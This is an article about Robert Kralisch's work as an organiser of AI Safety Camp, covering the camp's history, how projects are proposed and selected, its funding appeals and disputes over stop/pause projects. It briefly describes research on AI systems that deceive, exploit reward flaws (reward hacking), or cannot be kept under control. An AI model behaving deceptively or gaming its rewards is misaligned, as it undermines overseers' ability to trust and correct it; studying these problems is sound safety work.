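# Robert Kralisch as an organiser of AI Safety Camp

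## What is AI Safety Camp, and how did Robert Kralisch come to help run it?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online programme in which small teams work for about three months on projects meant to make artificial intelligence less dangerous. It began in April 2018 as a ten-day research retreat on Gran Canaria. Robert Kralisch, an independent researcher with a background in cognitive science, was one of three organisers of the 10th edition (AISC10), which ran from January to April 2025. He had led a team at the camp two years earlier.

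In a December 2023 funding appeal, AI Safety Camp described itself as "primarily a learning-by-doing training program" for people outside the AI safety hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Participants take part remotely alongside a degree or a job, and many come to test whether they can do this kind of work. A research lead proposes each project, picks a team from the applicants and guides the work. In the invitation to AISC10, AI Safety Camp said its purpose was "ensuring future AIs are either reasonably safe or not built at all". It welcomed plans to stop or pause AI development as well as work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

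### How the camp came to rely on research leads

The camp started because Linda Linsefors wanted colleagues. She has a doctorate in physics, and has been an intern at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of alignment, and a participant in Refine, a fellowship for alignment researchers. In November 2017 she went to an effective altruism conference in London to look for people to do AI safety research with, and left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others, as Ellen and Linsefors (2018) describe in *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards*. Around then she met Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of Effective Altruism Netherlands. The two set up a Facebook group and a sign-up form, and a core team of volunteers formed within a week. Ellen ran meetings and logistics. He has since worked on arguments that humans could not keep a sufficiently advanced AI under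 control, and with groups that want to restrict AI development.

The founders planned a main camp for the summer of 2018, with a small trial on Gran Canaria beforehand. The original proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, gave the trial's dates as 12 to 22 April. The flat for the trial slept 12, but 32 researchers applied, so the organisers booked a whole hostel instead and ran the full event three months early. They accepted 25 people, 21 of whom could come. The participants formed five teams and prepared online for about six weeks before they met.

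The camp was supposed to be an "on-ramp" into research while using very little of experts' time, since few experts were free to train anyone. Participants therefore proposed the topics and formed teams around the most popular ones. Finding outside advisers was still difficult. If the organisers waited until the teams had settled on topics, busy senior researchers might not answer in time, but if they wrote earlier, they would contact many people with the wrong specialism.

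The pandemic pushed AISC4 online, and Ellen later counted it among the two weakest editions. The editions that concern Kralisch have also all been virtual. In 2022 the teams worked on problems that established researchers proposed and supervised. *Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* named John Wentworth and Beth Barnes among these mentors, and was aimed at people who did not yet trust themselves to choose a research problem. By AISC8, in 2023, each project had a research lead who worked on it as a full member of the team. For AISC9 the organisers put out an open call for project ideas and told applicants that the leads would review their applications directly.

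There were two practical reasons for this. First, mentors' time was scarce and other programmes were competing for it, so the camp looked for people who might become well-known researchers later. Second, reading applications from would-be team members had been the most time-consuming part of running an edition. Reviewers were often unsure whether an applicant suited a particular project, whereas a research lead usually knows whom they want to work with for three months.

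The new format still required judgement, but at an earlier point. Someone now had to decide whether proposals from fairly junior researchers made sense, and help improve them, across nearly every area of AI safety.

### Kralisch's team at AISC8

Kralisch says his background in cognitive science includes computational mathematics, neural networks, philosophy of mind and a thorough engagement with MIRI's view of the alignment problem. When AI Safety Camp introduced him to donors, it said that he had worked independently, at some point with money from the Long Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in effective altruism. The oldest post on his forum profile is an October 2021 commentary on researcher Richard Ngo's introduction to AI risk.

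Kralisch joined the camp in the usual way, by proposing a project. AI Safety Camp (2023) advertised it in January 2023 as one of 14 projects open to applicants, for an edition running from 4 March to 18 June. Anton Zheltoukhov, Sohaib Imran, Johnnie Pascalidis and David Liu joined him. Zheltoukhov was the team coordinator, responsible for scheduling meetings and checking on tasks. The team examined two frameworks for alignment research, "positive attractors" and "inherently interpretable architectures", and asked whether other researchers should adopt them.

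In Kralisch, Zheltoukhov, Imran and colleagues (2023), *AISC 2023 Progress Report for March*, Liu defined a negative attractor as a set of states that leads an AI system into failure, such as deceptive behaviour. A positive attractor is a set of states that builds resistance to such failures. Liu compared it to a vaccine, because it lowers a threat without guaranteeing a good outcome. One candidate is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. An AI system that could reason in this way might be less likely to pursue a narrow or badly specified goal. The idea appeals to researchers because the system would do much to keep itself aligned.

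Inherently interpretable architectures are AI systems designed from the start so that people can follow what happens inside them. Mechanistic interpretability, the more common approach, tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do after training. In the team's post *Inherently Interpretable Architectures*, Pascalidis proposed that such a system should give each function its own module and compute in a structure that people can read directly, such as a graph. Any plan to deceive would then have to appear in the graph. He conceded that some translation might be unavoidable, since the computations are likely to be mathematical and hard to read in any form.

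Kralisch wrote the part on method. He proposed that researchers start with a small system they definitely understand, enlarge it a little, and predict what it will learn and how quickly, given its training data, objective and training time. They would then test the prediction and, if it was wrong, return to the theory before enlarging the system again. The steps would get smaller as the system approached human abilities. He expected much of the predictive power to come from understanding the training data, perhaps more than from understanding the architecture.

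He also gave the team a design of his own to work on, the Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture. A cognitive architecture is a plan for how the parts of a mind, such as perception and decision-making, fit together. This one was to be neurosymbolic, combining neural networks with explicit symbols. Imran began a prototype and soon ran into the question of how the system should represent abstractions such as "red" or "speed". The team had started by treating an abstraction as a link in a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of points. But such a link only lists its members, so it offers no way to classify an object the system has never encountered. The team therefore considered representing abstractions as regions of a space.

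Pascalidis was responsible for looking for gaps in the reasoning, and he found one using neuroscience. If the brain makes decisions through nested rules, with the most abstract at the top, a protective rule should go at the top so that it constrains everything below. But lower stages in the brain can also influence higher ones, so in a system built the same way, a rule at the top would not reliably constrain the rest.

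This was the first research project Kralisch had led. He let the members investigate separately at first and planned to combine their lines of research later. He held many one-to-one meetings, gave presentations on concepts such as agency, and asked people about their approach and why they thought it useful. After the first month, he estimated that the project had made about 75 per cent of the progress he had aimed for. His ambitious goal for the camp was to have most of the prerequisites in place for a cycle of theory, prediction and experiment.

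The final results were more modest and entirely conceptual. In the summaries that AI Safety Camp (2023) published after the final weekend, the team called inherently interpretable architectures a promising complement to other interpretability research, but one limited mainly by how long such rigorous work takes. The case for the approach would be stronger if the field turned out to have more time, or if researchers could safely automate some of the manual labour of scaling up symbolic systems.

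The team was noticeably less enthusiastic about positive attractors. It thought the area might yield partial or even full solutions to alignment, and it named some safe projects, such as "checkpointing" during training to keep a model from taking unintended shortcuts. But it also thought the framework could encourage less safe research and distract people from a strict security mindset. Much of the work would need unusually careful researchers, and the team suspected that the agenda might attract less careful ones. It wanted research habits to improve before it recommended positive attractors as a major framework.

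That worry had a basis in the team's own work. *Intro to Ontogenetic Curriculum*, a post by one member, proposed mapping how people acquire values and concepts as they grow up, partly to learn how positive attractors arise in them. The post described the possible lines of research as ranging from "pretty safe" to "that's a capability research not safety, stop it now".

Five people discussed a question for three and a half months without a final experiment, which is weak evidence about either framework. It is better evidence of Kralisch's preparation for what he did next. He had proposed a research agenda, let others criticise it, and put his name to a conclusion that recommended holding back on half of it. Organisers need to examine other people's proposals in a similar way.

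### Why the camp needed a third organiser

In June 2023 the camp froze a year of salary for three people, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX put some of its grant money in doubt. The operations coordinator had to leave within months of AISC8, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run AISC9 on their own, as volunteers.

AISC9 was also far bigger than any earlier edition. The camp opened applications for 29 projects, about twice as many as at AISC8, and 159 people took part, compared with 251 in all eight earlier editions combined. Afterwards, Linsefors wrote for AI Safety Camp that the edition had the most participants and the fewest staff in the camp's history, and that it had proved two people could run the camp if necessary.

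They could do it by being less careful about selection. The two organisers had told donors during the preparations that, as volunteers, they "had to satisfice", and they listed not being selective enough as one of the programme's risks. They had turned down a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and only a fifth of the rest. Every proposal was also supposed to get individual feedback, which Linsefors called "the biggest bottleneck in our system". She asked for volunteers who could comment on proposals in particular research areas.

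By then the camp wanted a different sort of help. Its December 2023 appeal had argued for a third person to help with operations, because Linsefors and Ellen were researchers and "a little worn out" from running them. In about July 2024, Ellen told donors that the camp had found money for AISC10 salaries and for a "trial organiser" to help evaluate and refine the growing number of proposals. He did not name the person. Kralisch fits the description, since he appeared as an organiser soon afterwards and does this work, but that does not establish that Ellen meant him.

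In 2023 Kralisch was a research lead at the camp, not a member of staff. When AISC9 ended in April 2024, the staff were Linsefors and Ellen, and the money Linsefors reported having was enough to pay them both for one more edition. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch, 2024), the invitation for AISC10, appeared on 23 August 2024 under all three names, so he joined between April and August. The camp's accounts for AISC10 include salaries for three organisers.

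How the other two chose him is less clear. Linsefors and Ellen had a chance to see him at work at AISC8, where each of them also led a team. Kralisch had since become more visible as a writer. On 29 April 2024 he posted five essays on the forum LessWrong, including one that set out his cognitive architecture and another that separated competence from intelligence, a theme he had covered in a draft for his team the year before. By the end of 2024 he was also informally mentoring junior researchers.

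Those essays follow his main research interests. He wants clearer definitions of terms such as agency, intelligence and embodiment, and explores cognitive architectures that people can interpret. He also works on simulator theory, which treats a large language model as a simulator of many possible characters, with no fixed character of its own. These interests are close to the projects he looks after at the camp, which he describes as "technical AI Safety research" and "conceptually sound approaches to AI Alignment".

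## How does an edition run, from proposal to final presentation?

An edition takes about eight months, less than half of which is spent on research. Linsefors and colleagues sent out the AISC10 invitation three weeks earlier in the year than the AISC9 one, according to the dates in GreaterWrong's *AI Safety Camp*, an index of forum posts. The organisers chose the projects in the autumn, and the research leads chose their teams before Christmas so that work could start in January.

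AISC11 kept to nearly the same calendar a year later. The AISC10 dates below come from AI Safety Camp's invitation to prospective leads. For AISC11, the two proposal deadlines come from its own invitation, and the closing date for team member applications comes from the project announcement. The other AISC11 dates come from a copy of *11th edition*, AI Safety Camp's web page for applicants. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's independent listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, has the same first and last days.

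| Stage | AISC10 | AISC11 |
|---|---|---|
| First proposals due | 22 September 2024 | 28 September 2025 |
| Refined proposals due | 20 October | 19 October |
| Team applications open | 25 October | 1 November |
| Team applications close | 17 November | 23 November |
| Leads finish choosing teams | 22 December | 21 December |
| Opening weekend | 11–12 January 2025 | 10–11 January 2026 |
| Project work | 13 January – 25 April | 12 January – 19 April |
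| Final presentations (preliminary dates) | 26–27 April | 24–27 April |

### From first draft to accepted project

Anyone with an idea and some research experience could apply to lead an AISC10 project. A year of doctoral study, an internship at an AI safety organisation, or a completed programme such as the camp itself was enough. Two members of Kralisch's AISC8 team, Imran and Zheltoukhov, came back as leads. Applicants filled in a template for each proposal and could send as many as they liked, but could lead only one project. They could build on someone else's idea if they cited it and understood why it was worth pursuing. AI Safety Camp told applicants with questions to email Kralisch, and referred anyone who wanted ideas for stopping harmful AI to Ellen.

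The next four weeks were for revision. The organiser whose ideas best matched a proposal worked on it with the applicant, mainly by commenting on the document. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with someone from the camp, and any further help depended on how many people had applied. The organisers also asked for comments from former research leads and a few other people they trusted.

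Only the refined proposal counted towards the decision, because the organisers wanted applicants to respond to feedback first and did not expect anyone to arrive with a finished plan. This is sensible for a programme that takes fairly junior leads, since a first draft mostly shows whether someone has written research proposals before. A revision also shows how they take criticism, which probably matters more for someone about to lead a team of strangers. The drawback is that the organiser who helped shape a proposal then helps judge it, though comments from outsiders reduce that problem somewhat.

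The organisers had five days between the deadline for refined proposals and the opening of team applications. AI Safety Camp then published a list of 32 projects. For AISC11, they gave themselves almost two weeks, and the list had 27 projects. There seem to be no public figures on how many proposals they rejected for either edition.

One of the 32 was a project on tiling agents by Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents. Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own code. Demski calls the system before the change the predecessor and the system after it the successor. A set of properties "tiles" if its presence in both guarantees that self-modification will preserve those properties. If honesty towards its operators tiled, an honest system would never choose to remove its own honesty, and neither would its successor.

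Demski treats this mainly as a problem of trust. A system that expects its future self to act badly has a reason to change that future self, perhaps harmfully. So the research is largely a search for conditions under which one intelligence can trust another, including a later version of itself.

### The four criteria

The organisers first asked for a theory of change, an explanation of how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded. Demski gave three uses for tiling results. They could identify the conditions under which AI systems will want to keep their safety-relevant properties. They could help people work out when they are justified in trusting an AI system. They could also be used to test theories of rational choice, since there is something odd about a theory that a rational agent would abandon as soon as it could rewrite itself. This last use is further from safety, though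 Demski thought all three overlapped a great deal.

AI Safety Camp told AISC11 applicants that every project had "a plausible theory of change, under some reasonable assumptions", and that the assumptions differed between projects. Some people in the field think it will not be too hard to align an AI system with any given human, while others think nobody can ever make a fully autonomous AI system stay safe. The AISC10 projects accommodated both views. Ellen's own project was an attempt to prove mathematically that fully autonomous AI systems cannot be contained, while many other teams were working on ways to align or control AI. If Ellen is right, much of that work cannot achieve its final aim. Acceptance by the camp is therefore weak evidence that the organisers expect a project to work. The organisers encouraged applicants to decide for themselves which projects they believed in.

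The second criterion was the plan, and whether a remote team could carry it out in three months. Leads had to spend at least 10 hours a week on the camp. Over the 15 weeks of AISC10, that minimum comes to about 150 hours, or less than four weeks of full-time work. The organisers suggested that people with very ambitious projects choose a smaller goal within them. Johannes Mayer, for example, opened his AISC10 summary with the aim "Save the world by understanding intelligence". Within that, he proposed to work on how to model an environment so that a system can extract useful structure from it, such as the concept of a tree or the action of grabbing an object.

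Applicants also had to describe what could go wrong and how they would prevent it. AI Safety Camp named faster progress in AI capabilities as the most common risk, and said it would refuse any project it thought would advance capabilities more than safety. The worry is that a better understanding of how models work can help people build stronger models as well as safer ones.

The rule requires a comparison, so a project can advance capabilities somewhat and still be accepted. Zheltoukhov's AISC10 proposal is a good test of the rule. He believed that existing models could perform much better, without being changed, if they had better prompting and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. If so, current safety evaluations underestimate the risk. But the obvious way to demonstrate this is to build better scaffolding, which other people could then use. The organisers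 accepted the proposal but do not seem to have published their reasoning. Kralisch's team had faced the same difficulty at AISC8, when it decided that positive attractors might encourage unsafe research.

The last criterion was whether the lead had the skills, commitment and time to follow through. This mattered to the organisers because the camp would be advertising the project and helping to recruit people for it. A lead who quits halfway also wastes the time several other people have spent on the project that spring.

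AI Safety Camp made an exception for two proposals that had no lead when the list came out, and published them with a note that the team needed a lead before it could go ahead. One was for a white paper on a global pause on training runs larger than GPT-4's, and the other was for a series of video adverts for the Stop AI campaign.

Ellen had his own requirements for projects like these. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, he wrote that he takes projects with a well-defined scope and a robust way of helping to pause or stop AI. He also wants them to consider other communities' concerns about AI.

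### How research leads choose their teams

Once the list is public, the research leads make most of the decisions. AI Safety Camp described this arrangement for AISC9, advising applicants to write with the lead of their favourite project in mind. The organisers would help only if a project received an overwhelming number of applications. Leads had three weeks for interviews at AISC9. At AISC10, they had five weeks between the close of applications and the deadline for choosing a team.

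Project leads could choose applicants by almost any standard they liked. AISC10 leads who wanted to work in person could move into the EA Hotel in Blackpool, a residence connected with effective altruism, and give preference to applicants who would join them there. The organisers' only warning was that this might put off good people from other communities. One AISC11 lead, whose project was about using consumer pressure to change AI companies, excluded "rationalists, transhumanists, etc.", saying the project was for the values of most humans. Rationalists are the community around LessWrong, one of the places where the camp advertises.

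Leads also seem to have decided how many people to take. Mayer's team had three members including him, according to AI Safety Camp's published list of AISC10 results, while a team on interpretability had 23. Demski took on Norman Hsia, Roman Malov, Hanna Gabor and Paul Rapoport. There seems to be no public record of the first draft of his proposal, the feedback he received on it, how many people applied to him or how he chose among them. His topic belongs to the conceptual research that Kralisch looks after, but Kralisch may not have been the organiser who worked on the proposal.

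The camp has not given an acceptance rate for AISC10 either. For a rough comparison, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an estimate that part-time remote AI safety programmes accept close to 20 per cent of applicants, while selective full-time ones accept 3 to 10 per cent.

People could help teams they were not officially on, according to a comment under the version of the announcement that AI Safety Camp posted on LessWrong. Several names appear under two projects in the AISC10 results.

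### From the opening weekend to the final presentations

According to the AISC9 programme, teammates first met at the opening weekend, which also included one-to-one chats. Teams then met every week and otherwise set their own hours. A research lead had to guide the project and track milestones while doing research alongside the rest of the team. When the plan failed, which the organisers thought inevitable in research, the lead decided what to do next.

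AISC10 leads seem to have had the same freedom. Imran's accepted proposal was to study whether descriptions of reward flaws in a model's training data make it more likely to exploit those flaws, which is known as reward hacking. By the end, his team was instead reporting on whether larger models revise their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. The published rules don't provide for a second check of downside risk after such a change, so by March a team may have dropped the plan that the organisers carefully judged in October.

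Demski's project looked more like a course than a joint investigation. He gave a talk on his research agenda nearly every week and met each of the four members individually. If each session took an hour, they took up five hours a week before preparation, half the minimum for a lead. The team recorded the talks so that others could learn this line of research, and had edited some of the recordings by the time the camp published its results. All four members helped revise Demski's paper on his approach, and Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors.

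This fits the camp's aim of training people by having them do research, and it suits a problem that nobody was going to solve in 15 weeks. It is hardly a test of the tiling agents theory, though.

AISC9 had also required every team to have a team coordinator, the job Zheltoukhov had done for Kralisch at AISC8. The role does not appear in the AISC10 invitation, announcement or list of teams, although one large team had two facilitators. This doesn't prove that the organisers dropped the requirement, but it suggests that they left the matter to the leads, one of whom advertised at AISC11 for a research manager to coordinate the parts of a project on evaluations.

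The camp has raised the minimum time it expects of ordinary team members. At AISC9 it was 5 hours a week, including the team meeting, and by AISC11 it was 10 hours a week for everyone. For AISC10, the camp published a minimum only for leads.

An edition ends with presentations. AISC9 spread them over four days. The organisers provisionally scheduled AISC10's for the last weekend of April 2025. For AISC11 they said they would probably hold an online conference "again", so AISC10 most likely ended with one too. There is no public account of what Demski's team presented. The organisers advise people not to commit at the start to working beyond the end of the programme, but to carry on if the team works well. Demski, Hsia and Malov were still meeting regularly when the AISC10 results came out.

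### Rule changes for AISC11 and AISC12

For AISC11 the organisers limited each applicant to two proposals. They gave no reason, but their workload is a likely one. They still commented on the documents and promised a call to everyone who applied on time, and Linsefors had already described individual feedback as the camp's main bottleneck.

They also wrote separate entry requirements for projects to stop harmful AI. The AISC10 requirements were based on research experience, so a second-year doctoral student who had never campaigned automatically qualified to lead a campaign, but an experienced union organiser qualified only if the camp counted other experience as research. Leads of these projects must now have overseen work in the same area, or have a solid plan for recruiting teammates who have. AI Safety Camp gave the example of organising tech workers to gain bargaining power, which requires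 someone who has done it before. The requirements for leads of research projects were the same as in the previous year.

Team members could now fill in one generic application for all the projects. This saves applicants time, but it gives a lead less information than an application written for one project.

The other difference was that AISC10 leads could apply for a stipend, while the camp had no funds for stipends when applications for AISC11 opened. Even if a grant arrived in early October, it would cover only participants in low-income countries. Most people who joined AISC11 therefore had to plan on working unpaid for 10 hours a week over 14 weeks.

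Less information is available about AISC12. Larkin lists team applications as opening on 13 November 2026 and closing on 29 November. If those dates are right, applicants had 16 days, compared with about three weeks in each of the two previous editions.

A change in how the organisers judge proposals would matter more. While raising money for AISC12, AI Safety Camp said it intended to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously during the application process, partly to help participants develop better research intuitions. It did not explain how it would evaluate them. Until now, a proposal has needed a theory of change that works under some reasonable set of assumptions, and applicants have had to judge those assumptions themselves. If the organisers judge them too, they will have to take sides on questions the camp has deliberately left open.

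## Who did what on the organising team, and what could it afford?

Kralisch and Ellen stayed on as organisers for AISC11. Linsefors, the third AISC10 organiser, left because she wanted to do other things, and the camp did not raise enough money to replace her.

### How the organisers divided the work

When Linsefors and Ellen ran the camp on their own, they divided applicants' questions by subject. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, Linsefors asked people to write to Ellen about stop/pause projects, which aim to halt, slow or restrict AI development. She handled all other questions herself until Kralisch took them over for AISC10.

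The three organisers shared the proposals. In its template for applicants, AI Safety Camp suggested either letting anyone with the link comment on a draft or giving all three organisers access.

Linsefors explained in January 2025 that any of the three organisers could accept a project without the others' agreement, and that all three would then support it. They did not all like every project, but they thought the variety was worth it.

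This rule matters because the organisers disagree about what is worth doing. In the comments on AI Safety Camp's AISC11 funding appeal, Ellen wrote that he worries about projects which assume it is simple to make large machine learning systems safe. Companies could use such work to make dangerous systems look safe, which is called "safety-washing". Linsefors also wanted to slow AI down, but thought it was worth trying to solve alignment at the same time. If every project had needed all three votes, some of the technical research Kralisch looks after might have been harder to get approved.

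The division became more formal for AISC11. Ellen coordinated "Stop/Pause AI" projects and Kralisch coordinated "Conceptual and Technical AI Safety Research". In its invitation to project leads, AI Safety Camp still promised help from the organiser whose ideas matched best, but there were now only two organisers to choose from.

The split was uneven. Ellen estimated that the camp had hosted about five stop/pause projects in each of 2024 and 2025, and roughly five times as many projects of other kinds. If the 27 projects listed for AISC11 divided the same way, Kralisch was responsible for around 22 of them. He had shared that side of the work with Linsefors at AISC10. This explains why the camp wanted a third organiser mainly to help him evaluate technical proposals.

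Kralisch also co-wrote the AISC10 invitation and was still the contact for research questions when the camp raised money for AISC12. Ellen said each organiser spent at least half their time on general communications and operations, so Kralisch presumably did plenty of that too. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown, and there is no public list of the proposals he revised, accepted or turned down.

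Fundraising was mostly Ellen's job. In January 2025 Linsefors said this was because Kralisch was still new and she herself did not write grant applications. Ellen also posted the AISC12 appeal a year later.

### Why Linsefors left

In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors wrote that she had helped organise AISC1, AISC8, AISC9 and AISC10, and that Ellen had helped with every edition except AISC2. She said that she would not organise an 11th edition and that the camp was in good hands with Ellen and Kralisch.

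One donor, Austin Chen, wondered whether a vicious cycle had begun, with organisers leaving for lack of money and the shortage of organisers putting off funders. Linsefors replied that she was tired of organising, because she stops feeling inspired after running the same event a couple of times and then finds it very draining to carry on. She still thought the camp was great and would be sad if it ended. The plan was for her to take a break and stay on as an adviser. On a later donation page, AI Safety Camp said she had moved back to research.

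Chen's worry does fit what happened next. Money did not cause Linsefors to leave, but it did affect whether the others could replace her.

### How money set the size of AISC11

In the 12 months before the AISC11 appeal, the camp raised $103,000. It received $65,500 through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, and $7,500 from other private donors. The remaining $30,000 came from individual grantors at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on risks to humanity's future. SFF did not give the camp one of its main grants. The camp heard that this was because about 100 projects had overwhelmed the fund, and because money had become scarcer since another large grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, withdrew from part of the field.

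The organisers therefore asked private donors to pay for AISC11, and told them what each amount would buy.

| Amount raised | Projects | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | A basic income for Kralisch and Ellen, without a full edition |
| $40,000 | 25 | Salaries for Kralisch and Ellen |
| $70,000 | 35 | A third organiser as well |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends as well |

The sums at the lower levels depend on money left over from earlier camps, which the organisers conservatively estimated at $21,000. Adding that to $40,000 gives $61,000, or two salaries of $30,500. At the lowest level, $15,000 plus the surplus makes $36,000, or the $18,000 each that Kralisch and Ellen said they needed to avoid looking for other jobs in 2025. Going from $40,000 to $70,000 adds almost exactly one more salary.

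The number of projects depended mostly on how many people could evaluate proposals and support teams, because an extra project costs the camp very little money but takes up an organiser's time.

In January 2025 the appeal had raised only about $6,000. It needed $15,000 by 1 February, or the donors would get their money back. Ellen warned that if it fell short, the team might move on to other work and would then be much harder to bring back together. The appeal passed the minimum and eventually reached $45,115, which was enough for the two salaries but about $25,000 short of a third. The camp had promised 25 projects at that level of funding and listed 27.

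The gap between $70,000 and $300,000 was for stipends, at $1,500 for each research lead and $1,000 for each team member, plus 9 per cent in fees. For 40 leads and 150 team members, that comes to about $229,000. The organisers would pay research leads first, then team members in low-income countries, then everyone else. At AISC10 they had budgeted up to $36,000 for research leads and up to $28,000 for team members in low-income countries, but they did not have the $78,000 that the remaining team members might have needed.

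Past participants differed on whether stipends were worth three-quarters of a budget. Chris Leong, who led a project on AI advisers that help people make wise decisions, said his had reduced his financial stress and let him focus. Another, who had received about $900, thought the camp should have kept the money to pay its organisers for longer. SPAR, a similar part-time programme, runs without stipends. One of the camp's organisers largely agreed, saying that stipends provided not much more than 20 per cent of the value and were the least cost-effective part of the programme, which was why they came last on the list. The organiser still thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably a good use of money.

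### The appeal for AISC12

The camp's next appeal came with an offer from SFF to match every eligible dollar donated by 31 March 2026. Up to $90,000 of the matching money was left when the appeal opened. AI Safety Camp described two levels of funding. The first, up to $126,000, would cover salaries and project support, including as much as $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The second, up to $180,000, would let the organisers plan further ahead, and if they reached it they would try to hire another organiser.

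These totals seem to include the matching money, since AI Safety Camp's goal on Manifund was $90,000, exactly half of $180,000. Its minimum was $20,000. If the totals do include matching, donors had to give $63,000 to fund the first level in full. The plan was more generous than the one for AISC11. If there were 27 projects again, tools and computing would take at most $27,000 of the first $126,000, leaving $99,000 for salaries and other costs. The AISC11 plan had $61,000 for its two salaries.

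How much the camp raised is less clear, because it does not seem to have published a final figure. In late January 2026, with 41 days to go, the Manifund page showed no donations, but the camp's other donation page showed $20,000 towards a goal of $110,000. The other $90,000 is the matching money mentioned in the Manifund appeal. A later version of the appeal put the remaining matching money at up to $50,000, which suggests that donors had by then given about $60,000 that qualified for matching.

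Not all of that money would have gone to AISC12 either. On the other donation page, the organisers said they would spend SFF's contribution on the edition then approaching, probably AISC11, and listed stipends for people in low-income countries, reimbursements for teams and a $10,000 salary raise. They wanted to use some of the donors' own money for future salaries, and would start recruiting a third organiser if they received more than $40,000 for that purpose.

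They also wanted to use the extra time to help applicants examine their core assumptions before starting a project. The AISC12 appeal included the same plan for more rigorous evaluation, which partly addresses a complaint Leong made in 2025. He valued the camp but wanted it to filter projects more, since newcomers cannot always judge which directions are worth pursuing. Linsefors replied that the camp already required a theory of change that made sense. She had also told donors that projects only needed to meet a minimum standard and did not compete with one another. The new plan would keep a broad range of projects while requiring more of each one, but it would take more of the organisers' time per proposal, which the camp has had trouble paying for.

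AISC12 appears to be going ahead, since Larkin listed it in November 2026 with dates for team applications. Kralisch and Ellen were the two contacts in the appeal and are probably still the organisers. There is no public sign yet of a third organiser.

### Should donors be able to choose what they pay for?

Some of the camp's supporters thought its range of projects put funders off. A donor might want to fund interpretability research but not a campaign against AI companies, or the other way round. When one supporter suggested letting donors choose which area to fund, Ellen objected that the organisers spend at least half their time on work that serves every project, so it makes little sense to tie a salary to one area. He added that separate fundraising could split the team into factions, and said he would be uncomfortable with any arrangement that might pay him and Kralisch different amounts.

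The supporter understood this but thought the camp should try it at least once if the alternative was no funding. He compared the camp to a charity that provides both bed nets and cataract surgery, whose donors could reasonably want to fund only one. He also pointed out that a government employee might take a risk by leading a project at an organisation that hosts protest groups.

Ellen's argument is convincing for salaries, because even if a donor pays only for Kralisch's time, about half of that time still goes to running a camp that includes Ellen's projects. The argument is weaker for stipends, which go to particular people on particular projects. Ellen objected mainly to the paperwork for these, and he was not entirely against the idea if it meant covering more people.

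The camp has since moved a little towards its critics' position. In the AISC11 campaign, it told donors giving more than $15,000 that they could choose what to fund. Its later donation page offered "unrestricted support" as one of several tracks, which implies the others had restrictions. One donor gave $5,000 unrestricted.

### The argument over stop/pause projects and Ellen's role

Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave $1,000 to the AISC11 appeal but hesitated to give much more. He disliked the polarisation he thought the stop/pause framing introduces, and said that if he had to choose a side, he might prefer artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner.

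Ellen asked whether the framing was polarising, or only the way people had used it. He saw no need for alignment researchers and people trying to slow AI development to be opponents, since slowing it would give the researchers more time. He thought tension arose when alignment researchers helped AI companies, for example by developing shallow techniques that made products easier to sell. He told donors that one reason not to give was that some of the camp's alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Linsefors said she had suggested listing the stop/pause projects first on the website. She wanted people to pursue them with as little polarisation as possible, but did not think the camp could leave them out.

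This exchange did not settle much, because Chen and the organisers disagree about whether slowing AI down is a good idea. A donor who wants AGI sooner has a good reason not to fund a stop/pause project, however politely its members campaign. But only about a sixth of the projects were stop/pause projects, so most of a donor's money went to other work.

Others objected to Ellen personally. In a forum discussion of the appeal in January 2025, one past participant said that Ellen's activism, including his opposition to AI art, probably made the camp net negative. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it was reasonable to want to stop AI, but complained that Ellen made incomprehensible arguments with great confidence and reacted badly when people explained what was wrong with them. Habryka said this was his main reason for not supporting the camp, and guessed that ending it would be marginally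 good. He did not accept the camp's earlier record as a defence, because he thought the camp had changed. People close to it had told him it had got worse, and he had heard at least three or four conversations in which Ellen's involvement made people hesitate to take part.

Ellen answered that Habryka had passed judgement without giving specific reasons, and that people on the forum were too quick to sideline anyone with unpopular ideas. Habryka said people had already spent many hours giving Ellen detailed feedback. Ellen replied that he would be interested in Habryka's reaction once the AISC10 project on uncontrollable AI had expressed a core part of the argument mathematically.

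Linsefors doubted that Ellen's views had affected the quality of the projects, because he had not accepted any that she would have rejected, and the research leads were largely in charge after acceptance. She would also have been surprised if many people were avoiding the camp because of him. AISC10 received 405 applications, 65 per cent more than the previous edition, which gives her some support. But the total could have risen even if some experienced researchers stayed away, and those are the people Habryka is most likely to hear from.

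It is also unclear how much funding the dispute cost the camp. One supporter suggested that Ellen's public stance made it politically impossible for Open Philanthropy to fund the camp. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had assessed the camp replied that the leadership's part in Stop AI protests had not influenced its decision to turn the camp down.

Linsefors estimated that without someone committed to the camp for the long term, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of ending each year for lack of organisers. Ellen had always filled that role. Linsefors thought Kralisch might be able to take it on one day, but that it was too early to say.

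Linsefors was more confident that Kralisch could do her job, and vouched for him as a good replacement. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher who had taken part in AISC6, also thought there was a good chance that he could. Bushnaq knew that Kralisch had good technical knowledge and had heard that he fitted in well as an organiser. Linsefors's opinion counts for more, since she had worked with Kralisch on AISC10. Bushnaq had argued with Ellen about the control of AGI and thought Ellen was wrong, but he still considered the recent camps very good, and he gave $5,500.

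Kralisch does not seem to have joined the argument in public. Ellen twice told donors that Kralisch would have his own thoughts on these questions, but Kralisch wrote none of the 31 comments on the Manifund appeal.

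## What did the editions he helped run produce?

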